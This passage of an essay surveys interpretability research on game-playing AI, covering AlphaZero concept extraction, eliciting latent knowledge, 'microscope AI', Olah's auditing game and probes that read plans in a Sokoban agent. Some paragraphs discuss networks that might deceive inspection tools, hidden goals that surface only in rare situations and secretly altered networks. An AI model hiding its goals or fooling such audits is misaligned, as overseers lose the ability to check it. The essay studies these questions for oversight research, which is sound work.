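Schut and colleagues' method of finding concepts is also encouraging, because they could compare AlphaZero's chosen lines with inferior ones without defining what makes a position good. Researchers could make the same comparison in a system whose objective they didn't know, provided it had something like AlphaZero's value estimates. They might find a direction in its activations such that activity along it rises whenever the system rates a plan highly. They would still have to work out what in the outside world causes the rise, and a direction that tracks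 winning in some situations could track something else in others.

A discussion on the forum LessWrong linked Schut and colleagues' work to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even where people can't check the answer. Collin Burns and colleagues had worked on this problem in 2022. They used pairs of contrasting statements, without labelling any as true or false, to find directions in a language model's activations that correlated with truth. Burns has argued that such methods should continue to work on superhuman systems. One reason to think so is that nobody has to supply the right answers.

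Reliable reports of this kind would make it less important to read a system's goals. If a system reported the predicted effects of its plan, people could reject a harmful plan without knowing its purpose. But the reports would leave out any effects the system failed to predict. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 99% shortly before it lost a ring of stones, and better elicitation would only have produced the same wrong estimate.

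Another idea is to use a model only as a source of knowledge, which Hubinger (2019) calls "microscope AI" in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, proposed training a model to make predictions, examining what it had learned and leaving people to act on the results. For example, instead of using Google Translate to translate text, someone could extract the knowledge of languages that its translations depend on. A model used this way would take no actions in the world, so its goals would matter less.

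Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero in much this way, as a source of chess knowledge rather than an opponent. Unlike the system Olah proposed, AlphaZero learned by acting, and readers of Hubinger's post disagreed about whether a system trained like that could safely serve as a microscope. Olah also thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act for themselves, and the history of game programs supports this. Players learned about the 3-3 invasion, the advance of the h-pawn and the split in backgammon from the programs' ordinary outputs, which are moves and evaluations. Of the players in these cases, only the four grandmasters studied ideas that researchers had taken from inside a network.

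### Reasons for doubt

Schut and colleagues chose which concepts to teach partly by whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn them, a test that removed nearly all the candidates. This makes sense in a study of teaching, but someone checking a system for dangerous goals can't ignore the parts that are hard to learn. The same test might remove a goal that affected few decisions or made sense only in combination with many other features.

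Games also provide an outside check on whether people have understood a system's ideas. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because Elo ratings measure how well a person or program plays, and they note that validating a new concept would be harder at the frontiers of science or medicine. A chess player who misunderstands an idea will eventually lose games because of the mistake. But if a researcher misreads a system's goal, the system may keep behaving as expected until it reaches a situation where pursuing its real goal requires different actions from pursuing the assumed one.

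The rules of a game also determine what counts as winning. Chouard ended his report from Seoul by warning that people who hand real-world decisions to AI will have to define the "winning positions" themselves, which he called a political issue rather than an engineering one. Even if they could read a system's goal perfectly, they would still have to decide whether it was the right goal.

Another difference is that AlphaZero's training gave it no incentive to hide anything. It was rewarded for winning, and what researchers could read in its activations had no effect on its results. Olah hopes that auditing, which means examining what a network has learned before using it, could catch many problems. Hubinger adds the condition that the network isn't trying to deceive the tools used to examine it. Researchers could also create a misleading network themselves if they reward it for looking good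 under those tools.

People can also misread a system that isn't concealing anything. AlphaGo looked weaker than it was because its opponents and commentators were counting points. A system with an unfamiliar goal could appear incompetent or harmless to anyone who judged it by a more familiar goal.

Players trained with KataGo for years without noticing its weakness with rings, which hardly ever showed in normal play. A goal that led to unusual behaviour only in rare circumstances could escape notice in the same way. Exposing the flaw took a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, so researchers looking for hidden goals will probably also need to search for revealing situations instead of relying on long experience with a system.

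Olah's team tested its tools with what it called the auditing game, which researchers could adapt to this question. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it classified any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors.

A version for Go would directly test whether people can read a system's goals. A developer could train one program to win, a second to win by as much as possible, and a third to win with a secret bonus for holding the top left corner. Players would try to identify each program's objective from its games, and researchers would try to do so from its activations. The developer would know the objectives and could check both groups' answers, which is not possible elsewhere. The test would still be easier than the problem that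 worries people, because none of the three programs would have a reason to resist inspection.

### Olah's conjecture

Even if researchers can read today's networks, stronger ones may be harder to read. According to Hubinger, Olah expects the difficulty to change direction more than once as models improve. Very simple models are easy to read because each of their numbers has a clear meaning. Larger ones are more confusing, and Olah thinks this is because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Still better models become clearer again. For instance, Olah found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet.

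Olah conjectured that this improvement would continue until models reached about human level, after which their concepts would remain crisp but become increasingly alien to people. Hubinger thinks the decline may only reflect the limits of an unaided human reader. With help from other AI systems, people might still understand stronger networks, or at least not fall further behind.

One reader asked where AlphaGo Zero would fall on this curve. Olah replied that any answer would be wild speculation without a long study of the network, but that AlphaGo Zero must have abstractions human players lack. He hoped people could understand them with effort. He expected the curve to decline gradually, with ideas that are extremely useful once mastered but take more and more work to learn.

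The evidence from games is mixed. Some of Stockfish's scores became harder to read from AlphaZero's network as it improved, which fits the conjecture, but a network can stop tracking a crude formula and still use ideas a grandmaster would understand. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers, where most concepts became no easier to read, either select a move or compute features outside their set of concepts. If those layers compute such features, the probes would have missed the ideas that matter most for the conjecture.

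A better test would measure how much work it takes people to understand a program. Researchers could save versions of it from well below human strength to far above it, and give strong players puzzles from each. They would count how many worked examples a player needs to get noticeably better at predicting that version's moves in new positions. If Olah is right, the number should rise steadily once the program passes human level. They would have to measure improvement rather than the raw score, because players would score highest on a human-level program just by guessing the moves they would make themselves.

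### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have had more success at finding out what a game agent is about to do. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent that plays Sokoban had learned to plan on its own. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player, in this version, pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Unlike AlphaGo, the agent has no programmed search that tries out future moves, but its network processes each position three times before acting.

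They counted an agent as planning only if it formed a sequence of future actions, evaluated that sequence by its predicted consequences and let the result influence what it did. They guessed that an agent planning in Sokoban would keep track of two facts about every square.

1. Will the agent step onto this square later, and if so, from which direction?
2. Will the agent push a box off this square later, and if so, in which direction?

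Each question has five possible answers: the four directions and "never". The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the answers for a square from its 32 numbers in one layer. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself.

The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a step missing. The researchers could also watch the agent extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and sometimes replace a short, blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate, which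 suggests that it used the extra time to improve its plan.

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues altered them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then changed the numbers for selected squares:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ contains the 32 numbers for the square in column $x$ and row $y$, and $w_k$ contains the probe's weights for answer $k$. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with weights from randomly initialised probes. Each figure below covers 200 levels and is an average over five sets of weights.

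| Layer | Agent takes the long route | Same, with random weights | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The interventions clearly worked, but the control for the agent's own route is weaker than its average success rates suggest. Those rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so in every layer at least one of the five random sets must have succeeded more than half the time. Almost any disturbance on the short route may sometimes send the agent the other way. The box results in the third layer are more convincing, because random changes there hardly ever worked.

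The researchers also followed the agent through the first 50 million steps of its training. It began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well. This supports the view that the plans and the benefit develop together, though the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

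The probes reveal what the agent plans to do in one level, which is different from its goal. The interventions show this difference, because they counted as successes only if the agent still solved the level. In every success, the researchers changed the agent's route, but it still put all four boxes on targets. To find the goal, they would need a different kind of change, such as one that made the agent push boxes onto squares that aren't targets. They also knew the rules of Sokoban when they chose their two questions. For a system with an unknown goal, they would have to guess which facts its plans were made of.

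Still, a readable plan can be useful even if nobody knows the goal behind it. The probes often show where a box is headed several moves before the agent pushes it. Someone watching could stop the agent before it pushed the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently.
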